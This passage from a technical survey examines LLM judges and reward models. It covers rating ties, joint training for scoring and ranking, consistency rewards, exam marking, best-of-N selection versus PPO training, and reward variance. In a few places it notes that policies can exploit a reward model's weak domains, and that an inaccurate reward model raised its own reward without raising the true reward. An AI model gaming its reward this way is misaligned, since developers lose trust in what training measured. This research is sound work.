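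Training can also widen the gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained for reasoning, had a conflict rate of 58.75%, about twice the ordinary chat version's 29.73%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics weakened the model's ability to judge. This is a guess based on one pair of models, but the difference is too large to treat the conflict rate as fixed by a model's size or design.

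### Unstable and bunched ratings

A model's ratings can be unreliable because they may change when it rates the same response again. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues had 12 models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, rating each response ten times with some randomness in the output. An individual rating matched the model's most common rating for that response 70% to 80% of the time for the most consistent models, and 40% to 50% of the time for the least consistent.

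The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Each prompt had one response that GPT-4 preferred and one it rejected, and some judges rated even the rejected responses 7 to 8 out of 10 on average. A judge that sees one response at a time has nothing to compare it with, and most responses look good on their own.

Girrbach and colleagues report how often the preferred response scored strictly higher, and how often it scored at least as high. Subtracting one figure from the other gives the share of ties:

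| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tied | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale helps only if the judge can tell the responses apart. Llama's main problem on the five-point scale was ties, and it rarely put the pair in the wrong order. The ten-point scale broke many of those ties, mostly in the right direction. It also broke ties for InternLM, but the resulting order was close to random.

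To get finer scores, Girrbach and colleagues also tried reading the model's internal signals. One method takes a weighted average of the possible ratings, as G-Eval does. Another uses the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. A third trains a linear probe on the model's internal state. In the table, the ranking figure is each method's average accuracy on ten benchmarks of pairwise choice, and the scoring figure is its average correlation with reference ratings on seven benchmarks of single ratings.

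| Method | Qwen3-14B, ranking | Qwen3-14B, scoring | Phi-4, ranking | Phi-4, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rating from 1 to 10 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Weighted average of ratings | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Qwen3-14B, a general language model, ranked answers better with its "yes" probability than with its written ratings, but the probability tracked the reference ratings less well. This is direct evidence that ranking and scoring quality can diverge within one model. Most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A small difference, such as 0.99 versus 0.97, can still put two answers in the right order, but the probabilities match ratings from 1 to 5 poorly because mediocre answers are also pushed toward 0 or 1.

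No method was best for every model. Weighting improved Phi-4's ranking without affecting its scoring, but it made Qwen3-14B much worse at both. A developer would have to test the method on the judge they plan to use.

Girrbach and colleagues argue that real-valued scores solve the calibration problem because a developer can stretch or shift them without changing their order. Rescaling can spread out bunched scores, but it can't fix the error in the pass-mark example, because any adjustment that preserves the order of all the scores keeps the wrong answer at 0.5 above the correct one at 0.2. Scores that are too high on some prompts and too low on others need a correction that depends on the prompt.

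### Learning to score and rank in one model

If the two abilities differ, training one model for both might make it worse at each. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this with *Prometheus 2*, an open evaluator. They began with 20,000 instructions, each with five responses rated from 1 to 5 on a stated criterion, which gave them 100,000 scoring examples. They then paired the five responses to each instruction in all ten possible ways and made the higher-rated response the winner, which gave them 200,000 comparisons. Because the comparisons came from the ratings, the two sets of labels could not contradict each other.

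Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two general language models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. They trained some versions on one format and others on both together. They also trained separate scoring and ranking models and merged their weights, as in DogeRM. In the table, scoring is the average correlation with GPT-4's ratings on three benchmarks, and ranking is the average agreement with human choices on three others.

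| Training | Mixtral, scoring | Mixtral, ranking | Mistral-7B, scoring | Mistral-7B, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.541 | 74.56% | 0.417 | 64.06% |
| Scoring only | 0.625 | 64.40% | 0.539 | 64.82% |
| Ranking only | – | 75.36% | – | 72.61% |
| Both together | 0.595 | 75.29% | 0.485 | 73.06% |
| Separate, then merged | 0.670 | 79.15% | 0.624 | 73.50% |

Joint training caused negative transfer in scoring, making both models worse at it than training on scoring alone. It barely affected ranking, which fell by 0.07 points for Mixtral and rose by 0.45 for Mistral-7B. Scoring may have suffered because the joint training set contained twice as many comparisons as ratings, but Kim and colleagues' table doesn't include a run with equal numbers.

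Better scoring also doesn't guarantee better ranking. In the scoring-only results, training Mixtral on ratings improved its scoring but made it ten points worse at ranking than the untrained model.

Merging gave the best scoring and ranking results for both models. The paper gives two figures for the merged Mistral-7B on one scoring benchmark, and using the lower one would reduce its average from 0.624 to 0.610, still well above the alternatives. Averaging the weights of several models can improve performance even if they all learned the same task, so Kim and colleagues ran a control with Mistral-7B. They merged two scoring models trained from different random seeds, then did the same with two ranking models. The merged scoring model reached 0.517, compared with 0.539 for a single scoring model, and the merged ranking model reached 72.21%, compared with 72.61% for a single ranking model.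 The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the two formats, at least in the smaller model.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues varied how much each specialist contributed to the merged weights. Scoring was best with equal shares, while ranking was best with 30% from the scoring model and 70% from the ranking model. They conclude that learning to rank helps scoring more than learning to score helps ranking. They tentatively suggest that merging works better than joint training because the tasks are similar enough for one set of weights to handle both, but different enough to interfere when a model learns them together.

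These results weaken the case for keeping two models. Separate training was useful, but merging the specialists' weights produced one model that outperformed each specialist at its own task. The evidence is limited, though, because GPT-4 supplied the reference ratings for the scoring averages, so those figures measure similarity to GPT-4 more than accuracy. The evaluator also had a reference answer in the scoring tests but not in the ranking tests. Joint training doesn't necessarily fail in larger and newer systems, since FARE was trained on five tasks together and outperformed several specialists.

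Kim and colleagues also had evaluators pick the better of two responses both by rating each one separately, with the higher rating winning, and by comparing them directly. The table shows agreement with human choices on Auto-J Eval, a benchmark of chat responses.

| Judge | Separate ratings | Direct comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (Mistral-7B) | 68.11% | 75.07% | 6.96 |
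| Prometheus 2 (Mixtral) | 66.54% | 79.98% | 13.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.04% | 82.90% | 21.86 |
| GPT-4 | 54.27% | 83.12% | 28.85 |

GPT-4 was the best of the four at direct comparison and the worst at rating responses separately. Equal ratings counted as errors, so its low result for separate ratings probably reflects many ties on a five-point scale. On HHH Alignment, another benchmark, the gap between GPT-4's two results was only 7.24 points, and its separate ratings beat those of both Prometheus models. The size of the gap depends on the questions as well as the judge, and the model that ranks best on a benchmark isn't always the best one for scoring.

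### Rewarding consistency

A developer can also train an evaluator to make its scores and verdicts agree. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) does this in the last of three training stages. The first stage fine-tunes a Qwen3-VL model on judgments that follow an explicit rubric. The second trains it to prefer judgments that ignore irrelevant features such as length and the order of the answers.

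In the third stage, the model judges the same material several times, either rating single answers or comparing two. Reinforcement learning rewards groups of judgments that agree across the two formats and penalises groups that contain contradictions. For example, a model that rates answer A at 4 and answer B at 3 should also choose A in a direct comparison.

On a test set of about 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter FairJudge was consistent in 65.52% of cases, compared with 60.59% for its base model and 53.76% for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. FairJudge's judgments still conflicted in about a third of cases. Yang and colleagues kept the test examples separate from the training examples, but both came from the same data pipeline, so the improvement may be smaller on other material.

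The comparison also doesn't isolate the consistency reward, because the base model had gone through none of the three stages. Yang and colleagues did remove each stage in turn when they measured agreement with reference verdicts. Without the third stage, agreement on a human-labeled test set fell from 76.83% to 74.50%. The third stage therefore helps accuracy, but this result doesn't show how much of the 4.93-point gain in consistency came from it.

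An evaluator can be consistent but wrong, for example if it always rates the longer answer higher and then chooses it. FairJudge doesn't seem to have become consistent in this way, because it agreed with human labels more often than its base model did (76.83% vs. 69.63%).

Training with a consistency reward can remove contradictions between an evaluator's scores and its rankings, but only labels with absolute meaning can put scores for different prompts on the same scale. Adding the same amount to both scores for a prompt leaves their order unchanged, so an evaluator's scores could match its rankings every time and still be on a different scale for every prompt. The reward model in the pass-mark example is perfectly consistent in this sense.

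### Where an absolute standard comes from

Training on comparisons alone therefore necessarily leaves a gap between ranking and scoring, but using one model for both doesn't appear to. Coarse output formats account for much of the disagreement in generative judges, and Prometheus 2 shows that one set of weights can improve at both ranking and scoring. The harder problem is obtaining labels that reflect the right absolute standard.

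Marking examinations is a good test because a mark depends on a convention about how many points to deduct for each mistake. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 mathematics problems on topics such as sequences and derivatives. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution with marks for each step, and the student's answer, then explained its reasoning before giving a mark.

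| Judge | Same mark as the expert | Wrong by 2 marks or more | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 7.57 |
| Second human grader (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% | 0.18 |

Human graders who shared a rubric mostly agreed with each other, so vague marking rules can't explain the models' errors. These models are no longer the newest, but they were already strong at solving high-school mathematics and still weren't reliable markers.

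Despite these figures, the judges may still rank students well. Suppose three students deserve 3, 5 and 8 marks, and a lenient judge gives them 5, 7 and 10. Every mark is wrong, and the mean squared error is 4, but the judge ranks the students correctly. A judge whose errors go in different directions might give them 5, 3 and 10, which has the same mean squared error but puts the first two students in the wrong order.

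Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by two marks or more. The largest group, 26 answers, involved the severity of an error. The model often gave partial credit for work that followed a calculation mistake, while the human graders applied the rubric strictly. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic that the graders penalised more heavily than the model did, and the remaining 18 involved issues such as skipped steps or unusual notation. Many of these errors are disagreements about how much a fault matters, which would often not show up in a ranking of two answers.

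The judges did better on language models' solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark as the expert on 67.6% of these, compared with 37.7% of the students' answers. A developer who checks a judge's scores only on model-written text could therefore overestimate how well it will mark students' work.

Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Asking Gemini 3 Pro to verify its work first lowered exact agreement from 37.7% to 35.3%, and a vote among several agents raised it only to 38.8%. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly marked answers in a standard style, but the marks for 88.9% of them were still off by at least two. Even with two graded answers to the same problem in the prompt, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro stayed below 40% exact agreement. Mao and colleagues propose fine-tuning evaluators on marks awarded under a rubric, which would supply the absolute labels that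 comparisons lack.

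## Does a model that ranks well also select and train well?

Selection doesn't need scores that are comparable across prompts, because all the candidates answer the same prompt and the system returns only the top-scoring one. But how well selection works depends on how often the policy is right and on the evaluator's error rates.

### One verifier on an easy task and a hard one

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. A developer runs it on 10,000 answers to each of two problem sets. The policy that generated the answers is right 10% of the time on the first set and 1% on the second.

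| | Easier problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct answers accepted | 950 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 180 | 198 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 84% | 32% |

The verifier's error rates are the same in both columns. But the harder problems have 99 wrong answers for every correct one, so even with a 2% error rate, the verifier accepts more wrong answers than correct ones.

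A pairwise test would miss this difference. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the verifier picks the correct one 96.5% of the time on either set, if a coin toss decides the cases where it accepts or rejects both. Drawing more samples wouldn't help much either, because it only makes it more likely that at least one answer passes. On the harder problems, a randomly chosen accepted answer has a 32% chance of being correct however many candidates the policy writes. To raise that to 84%, the verifier could accept only about 0.18% of wrong answers, one-eleventh of its current rate.

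The same error rates can therefore be good enough for one task and useless for another. A specialist verifier with these error rates would have the same problem, so the example doesn't favour separate models. But a general verifier that is equally accurate in every domain may still be reliable in only some of them.

Reward models that return a score can also perform worse when given more answers to choose from. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models choose among up to 32 answers from the same policy. On MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems, many of the models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

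### Predicting best-of-16 results

RewardBench 2 is closer to real selection than a test on pairs of answers. Outside its section on equally good answers, each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. Malik and colleagues took most of its 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. Many older benchmarks reuse questions from the tests that developers later run on the finished policy, which can make a reward model's score look more predictive than it is.

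Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it selects answers. They had a small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, factual recall, general reasoning, chat and following exact instructions. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer per question. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of the answers they chose.

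Factuality was the most predictive part of the benchmark. The mathematics part predicted selection well in both mathematics and code, which suggests that some of the skill carries over between those domains. The parts on equally good answers and on staying on topic predicted less, but none of the seven outside benchmarks tests those skills directly.

The correlation comes from a single policy that Malik and colleagues chose because it was fairly weak. They also tried stronger policies, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. A RewardBench 2 score is therefore a good guide to which reward model will select better for a policy that often fails. A developer can't use the score to predict what share of the selected answers will be correct, because that depends on the policy, as in the verifier example.

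### Good selectors that were poor trainers

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched this policy. The two right-hand columns use different sets of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

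| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with the same lineage and similar prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two with the same lineage but different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three with a different lineage | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

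In the first group, the quality of the reward model hardly affected training. The reward model that scored 49.8 was the worst of the nine at selection, but its policy reached 60.2, compared with 59.8 for the policy trained with the reward model that scored 68.5. Each of these policies came within a point of 60.3, the result for a comparable model trained on the preference data without a reward model. Only very bad reward models clearly lowered the policy's score.

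Of the 17 reward models, the three with a different lineage were the best at selection but among the worst for training. The one with the highest benchmark score (72.6) produced a policy that averaged 54.5, barely above the starting point. A reward model that scored 22.1, below chance, produced a policy that averaged 54.2.

Those three reward models were still closely related to the policy. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT. Different teams trained the Instruct and SFT models in different ways, but both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and use the same tokenizer. Two of the three reward models were also trained on the same combined preference data as the top scorer in the first group. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original policy, and the gap remained. They also found a similar pattern with three other reward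 model benchmarks, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

In a related experiment, Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This suggests that a reward model's lineage influences its judgments, but the experiment doesn't establish that this preference caused the poor PPO results.

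### Equally good answers and identical ratings

Uneven gaps between scores can push a policy towards one of several correct answers, as in the first section, and can also discourage a correct one. Suppose a policy answers "Name a color of the rainbow" with red, green and brown, and a reward model scores them 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Both correct answers rank above brown, and best-of-3 returns red. But training that subtracts the average score of 1.5 gives red +1.5 and green −0.5, so it discourages green even though green is just as correct as red.

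RewardBench 2 tests for this in its Ties part, the set of 102 questions described in the first section, each with several correct answers. Doing well on the rest of the benchmark doesn't guarantee a high Ties score. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B averaged 75.5 overall but scored 67.4 on Ties, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b averaged 80.5 overall and scored 90.6 on Ties.

Generative judges often have the opposite problem, the tied ratings described in the previous section. Malik and colleagues tested each judge with two prompts, one to pick the best of the four answers and one to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. When rating separately, judges often gave several answers the same number. The benchmark awards half a point if the right answer ties with one other for the top rating, and a quarter of a point if all four tie. Each judge's published score comes from whichever prompt worked better.

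Identical ratings affect selection and training differently. In selection, the system has to choose at random among the tied answers, but it may still return a good one. In training that subtracts the average rating for each prompt, the policy learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer gets an 8, because every answer's reward becomes zero.

### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

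Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study a less extreme version of this problem, in which the scores differ but only slightly. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the reward over the outputs that the current policy writes for a prompt. For two outputs *y* and *y′* drawn independently from the policy, it equals half the average squared gap between their rewards:

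Var = ½ × E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while reward variance also depends on how far apart they are and on which outputs the policy is likely to produce.

In this example, a policy asked to simplify 16/64 writes the correct answer 1/4 about half the time, the unfinished answer 2/8 about half the time, and gibberish almost never. The table compares two reward models that both rank these outputs perfectly.

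| Output | Chance of being written | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | About 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2/8 | About 50% | −0.60 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | Almost 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reward variance | | 0.64 | 0.0004 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each output *y* has its own adjustable number θ(y), and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities π(y). The effect of a small change in θ(y) on the average reward is

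slope = π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

With reward model 1, the average reward is 0.2, so the slope for the correct answer is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With reward model 2, the average is 0.98, so the slope is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The first update therefore raises θ for the correct answer 40 times as much under reward model 1. Reward model 2 uses nearly all of its range to separate good answers from gibberish, which the policy almost never writes. Because gibberish is so rare, its slope is close to zero under both models, even though its reward is far below the average.

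A small slope at the start wouldn't matter much if it grew quickly. The first theorem in Razin and colleagues rules this out, and it covers ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. When reward variance is low, the slope's own rate of change is also small, so the policy can't quickly move to a region where it learns faster. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

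(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used for training.

The second theorem compares two reward models used to train the simple kind of policy described above. One is perfectly accurate but can make learning arbitrarily slow, because it gives almost the same reward to every output the policy is likely to write. The other ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives one very good output a much higher reward than everything else. The policy quickly learns to write that output, provided it already writes it occasionally.

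Razin and colleagues still find that accuracy protects against reward hacking, but at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection. Selection with reward model 2 would return 1/4 over 2/8 every time, because only the order of the scores matters, and a gap of 0.04 works as well as a gap of 1.6. In theory, then, perfect ranking is enough for selection but not for efficient training.

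### A different best teacher for each policy

Reward variance depends on what the policy writes, so the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly. In the first section's example, answer A divided 16 and 64 by 16, and answer B halved them four times. Suppose one reward model gives a high reward to A and the same low reward to everything else, while another does this for B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B gets useful feedback from the first model and hardly any from the second. The second model works better for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A. Razin and colleagues prove this in their third theorem for whole families of policies that start out equally good, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

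To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as a stand-in for true human preferences and trained five reward models to imitate it. The models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy, a small language model called Pythia-2.8B. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but squeezed its scores together. All the rewards were on a common scale, so differences in variance didn't come from the choice of units. The table shows how several measurements taken before training correlated with the increase in reward after one pass through the training prompts.

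| Measured before training | Increase in the reward used for training | Increase in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The last row averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of output. This average is the best predictor of true improvement, because a policy needs rewards that vary enough to give a strong training signal and are accurate enough to favor better outputs.

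The negative correlations for accuracy come partly from the design. There were only six reward models, and one of them had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.111, while the others ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy won't always correlate negatively with improvement. More surprisingly, for the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect imitation of ArmoRM raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself, which had a variance of 0.256.

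A second experiment used four publicly available reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, and the best reward model varied from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

Low variance might also explain why the Llama-based reward models trained the Tulu policy so poorly. Testing this would require measuring both their variance and their accuracy on that policy's outputs.

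### How far accuracy predicts the trained policy

Two studies from 2024 had already found accuracy to be an unreliable guide to training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same starting model, each with a different share of its labels reversed. They treated one of the ten as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect imitations, then repeated this with each model in the role of true reward, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it followed the imitation:

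share = (result with the imitation − starting result) / (result with the true reward − starting result)

All three results are average true rewards. Suppose a policy starts at 2 and reaches 6 when optimized for the true reward, but only 5 when optimized for the imitation. The share is then (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is a simple measure of *policy regret*, the true reward lost by optimizing for the wrong one.

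Accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. The reward models all shared the policy's lineage and differed mainly in label noise, so accuracy was more likely to predict the outcome than it would be among reward models from many developers.

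Selection and PPO training also called for different test pairs. Accuracy best predicted selection results when the test paired middling answers with poor ones, and best predicted PPO results when it paired very good answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO changes the policy more than selection does, so the policy soon writes answers near the top of the range and the reward model has to distinguish good answers from better ones.

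In this experiment, a model's calibration barely predicted how well it worked for choosing answers or training policies. A standard measure of calibration error had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with selection results and 0.06 with PPO results. The tutoring service still needs calibrated scores to set a pass mark.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy alone didn't determine how much of a measured gain was real. With similar accuracy, the true reward hardly fell under heavier selection in some cases and clearly fell in others. Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's score were the true reward plus random noise and both followed normal distributions. For example, if both had the same spread, the model would order 75% of random pairs correctly, and an output that scored 4 points above average would be only 2 points better on average.

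Frick and colleagues replaced the simulated preferences with real ones. They had each of nine general reward models score 16 answers per prompt for 8,000 prompts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to favour the chosen answer in each pair. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

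The trained policies had Arena scores from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. A larger reward model didn't always produce a better policy. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 1204, while the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173.

Among these nine, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with *worse* policies. Frick and colleagues built a replacement called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which includes the PPE Correctness questions used to test FARE and DeepSeek-GRM. PPE also has 16,038 human votes on pairs of answers, and accuracy on those votes correlated with the Arena results at 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. The researchers suggest that a policy in training can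 exploit any domain where its reward model is weak. A developer who wants one general evaluator may therefore need to consider its accuracy in its worst domain more than its average accuracy.

The evidence covers only nine reward models and one policy. In this experiment, DPO learns from answers written before training, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit the reward model than it would under PPO. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may need different properties in a reward model.

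### Scoring the candidates together

Most scalar reward models read one answer at a time, even when the system has to choose among several. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, trained a reward model for questions about images and videos that reads all the candidates at once. It works as follows:

1. The developer joins the question and the *N* answers into one sequence, with a separator between answers.
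2. The network processes the sequence once. Each answer's representation can draw on the question and the answers before it, but not on later ones.
3. A small network turns the internal state at the end of each answer into a score.
4. Training raises the best answer's share of the total, using loss = −log(exp(r_best) / Σ exp(rᵢ)). With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

Earlier answers can affect the scores of later ones, so Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to discourage the model from favoring particular positions. They also trained, on the same data, ordinary versions that read each answer separately. The table shows accuracy for the versions built on Qwen3-VL-4B.

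| Benchmark | Task | Answers read separately | Answers read together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | Choose from 2, images | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Choose from 2, images | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | Choose from 2, images | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| VideoRewardBench | Choose from 2, videos | 58.1 | 64.9 |
| MR²Bench-Image | Choose from 4, images | 49.6 | 58.8 |
| MR²Bench-Video | Choose from 4, videos | 40.6 | 47.5 |

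On images, the version that was better at choosing between two answers was nine points worse at choosing from four. The benchmarks also have different questions, so the number of answers isn't the only possible cause. With another base model, Molmo2-4B, reading the answers together was better on all six benchmarks, averaging 64.8 against 54.0.

Scoring answers jointly also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B with a reward model that scores answers jointly and with one that scores them separately, using four answers per prompt. The policy's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scores and to 55.8% with separate scores. On LLaVA-Bench, a similar test, joint scores raised the result from 92.4 to 97.0, while separate scores lowered it to 91.6. Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage to comparing answers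 directly. But their method also changes the training loss for sets of three or more answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The method also scores four answers up to 3.9 times faster, because the network processes a long video once instead of once per answer. But the accuracy tests used at most four candidates, so they provide little evidence about best-of-16 or best-of-100 selection. Even the strongest version, trained on about six times as much data, picked the best of four video answers only 50.7% of the time.

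Joint scores are of little use for a pass mark. Adding the same amount to all *N* scores leaves the loss unchanged, as it does when training on pairs, and an answer's score can also depend on the answers that come before it. A design that improves selection and training can therefore make absolute scoring harder, so a developer who needs all three has a reason to keep more than one way of scoring.

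### One recipe per policy or one model per criterion?

Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model instead of the finished model, applying the same data and training method to a model from the policy's own lineage. On this view, the failures in PPO are a reason to train a new reward model when the policy changes, but not to train separate models for correctness, safety and other criteria.

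The PPO results fit this reading fairly well. The reward models that failed came from a different lineage or were trained on different prompts; they were not specialised in the wrong criterion. Each of the nine matched reward models improved the policy's average across nine varied benchmarks, so one model could supply a useful reward for many tasks.

The training recipe also worked across criteria. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on each of two sets of comparisons and on both together. The table shows the best results for models that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT.

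| Training data | Factuality | Safety | Staying on topic | Mathematics | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu comparisons | 74.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| Skywork comparisons | 62.9 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 57.9 | 68.2 |

The combined model had the best average. It beat both single-source models on safety and came close to the better one on factuality, but it lost about five points on staying on topic and was the worst of the three at mathematics. Malik and colleagues also compared all three options on other base models, and the combined data gave the best average each time.

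If each reward model has to match its policy's lineage, using a separate model for each criterion multiplies the number of models needed. A developer with three policies and four criteria would need twelve specialist models, compared with three general ones.

However, it's unclear how much matching lineages matters. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2-7B-Reward produced one of the better results despite coming from a different family than the Llama policy, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B shared the policy's family and produced no improvement. That experiment used DPO, so it doesn't contradict the PPO results, but it suggests that retraining a recipe on a related model isn't always necessary or sufficient.

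Reward variance can also differ between domains under a single policy. A reward model might give clearly different scores to the policy's chat answers but nearly the same score to all its proofs. Rerunning the whole training recipe may not fix that. The developer might need more comparisons of proofs or a specialist reward model for mathematics, and the theorems don't show which would work better.

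A new recipe also doesn't resolve conflicts between criteria. For the boiling-water question, the reward model would still have to take the criterion as an input or produce a separate score for each one. Matching the reward model to the policy solves a different problem, so a developer may need to do both.

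## Does an evaluator carry over to new domains and criteria?

A reward model that suits its policy can still fail on a subject or criterion outside its training data. No training set covers everything, and even FARE, which beat several specialists, was trained to find faulty steps only in mathematics. A single evaluator is therefore much more useful if it also works on material it has never seen.

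### Comparing answers with a reference

Comparing an answer with a known correct one is often easier than judging it unaided, because the evaluator doesn't have to work out the right answer itself. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used reference answers in this way to extend reinforcement learning from mathematics and code to subjects such as medicine, law and economics. Fixed rules weren't enough, because only 60.3% of the mathematics problems they analysed, and 45.4% of the questions from many subjects, had a single numerical answer that a rule could check.

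They worked with two large collections of exam questions. One had 773,000 school mathematics questions, and the other had 638,000 college-level questions from at least 48 subjects. The college questions were originally multiple choice, so the researchers removed the wrong options and kept the correct one as the reference answer. They then built a verifier with 7 billion parameters:

1. They took 20,000 questions from each collection and trained a policy on them with reinforcement learning, sampling four answers per question.
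2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger general model, compared each answer with the reference and returned 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch.
3. They kept all 160,000 judgments and fine-tuned the smaller model on them. A policy in training writes answers of varying quality and format, which they expected to make the verifier more robust.
4. They used the verifier to train new policies on other questions from the same collections.

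The verifier can return its 0 or 1 directly, or a graded reward based on its confidence:

reward = P(1), if the verdict is 1

reward = 1 − P(0), if the verdict is 0

An answer's reward is the probability that the verifier accepts it, so an answer that it rejects with 80% probability gets 0.2. The verifier checks only the last line of the answer, so it would accept a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s, even though that method is invalid.

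Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in a later version of the paper that a 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6%. That lead can't all be credited to the verifier, because training on similar questions helps a policy whatever supplies the reward. In the 2025 experiments, training with a simple rule that checked whether the response contained the reference answer raised the small policy's score on mathematics from 43.4% to 57.2%, well above the large model's 47.4%. On the college questions, training with the same rule raised the small policy's score from 15.0% to 24.2%, compared with 22.6% for the large model.

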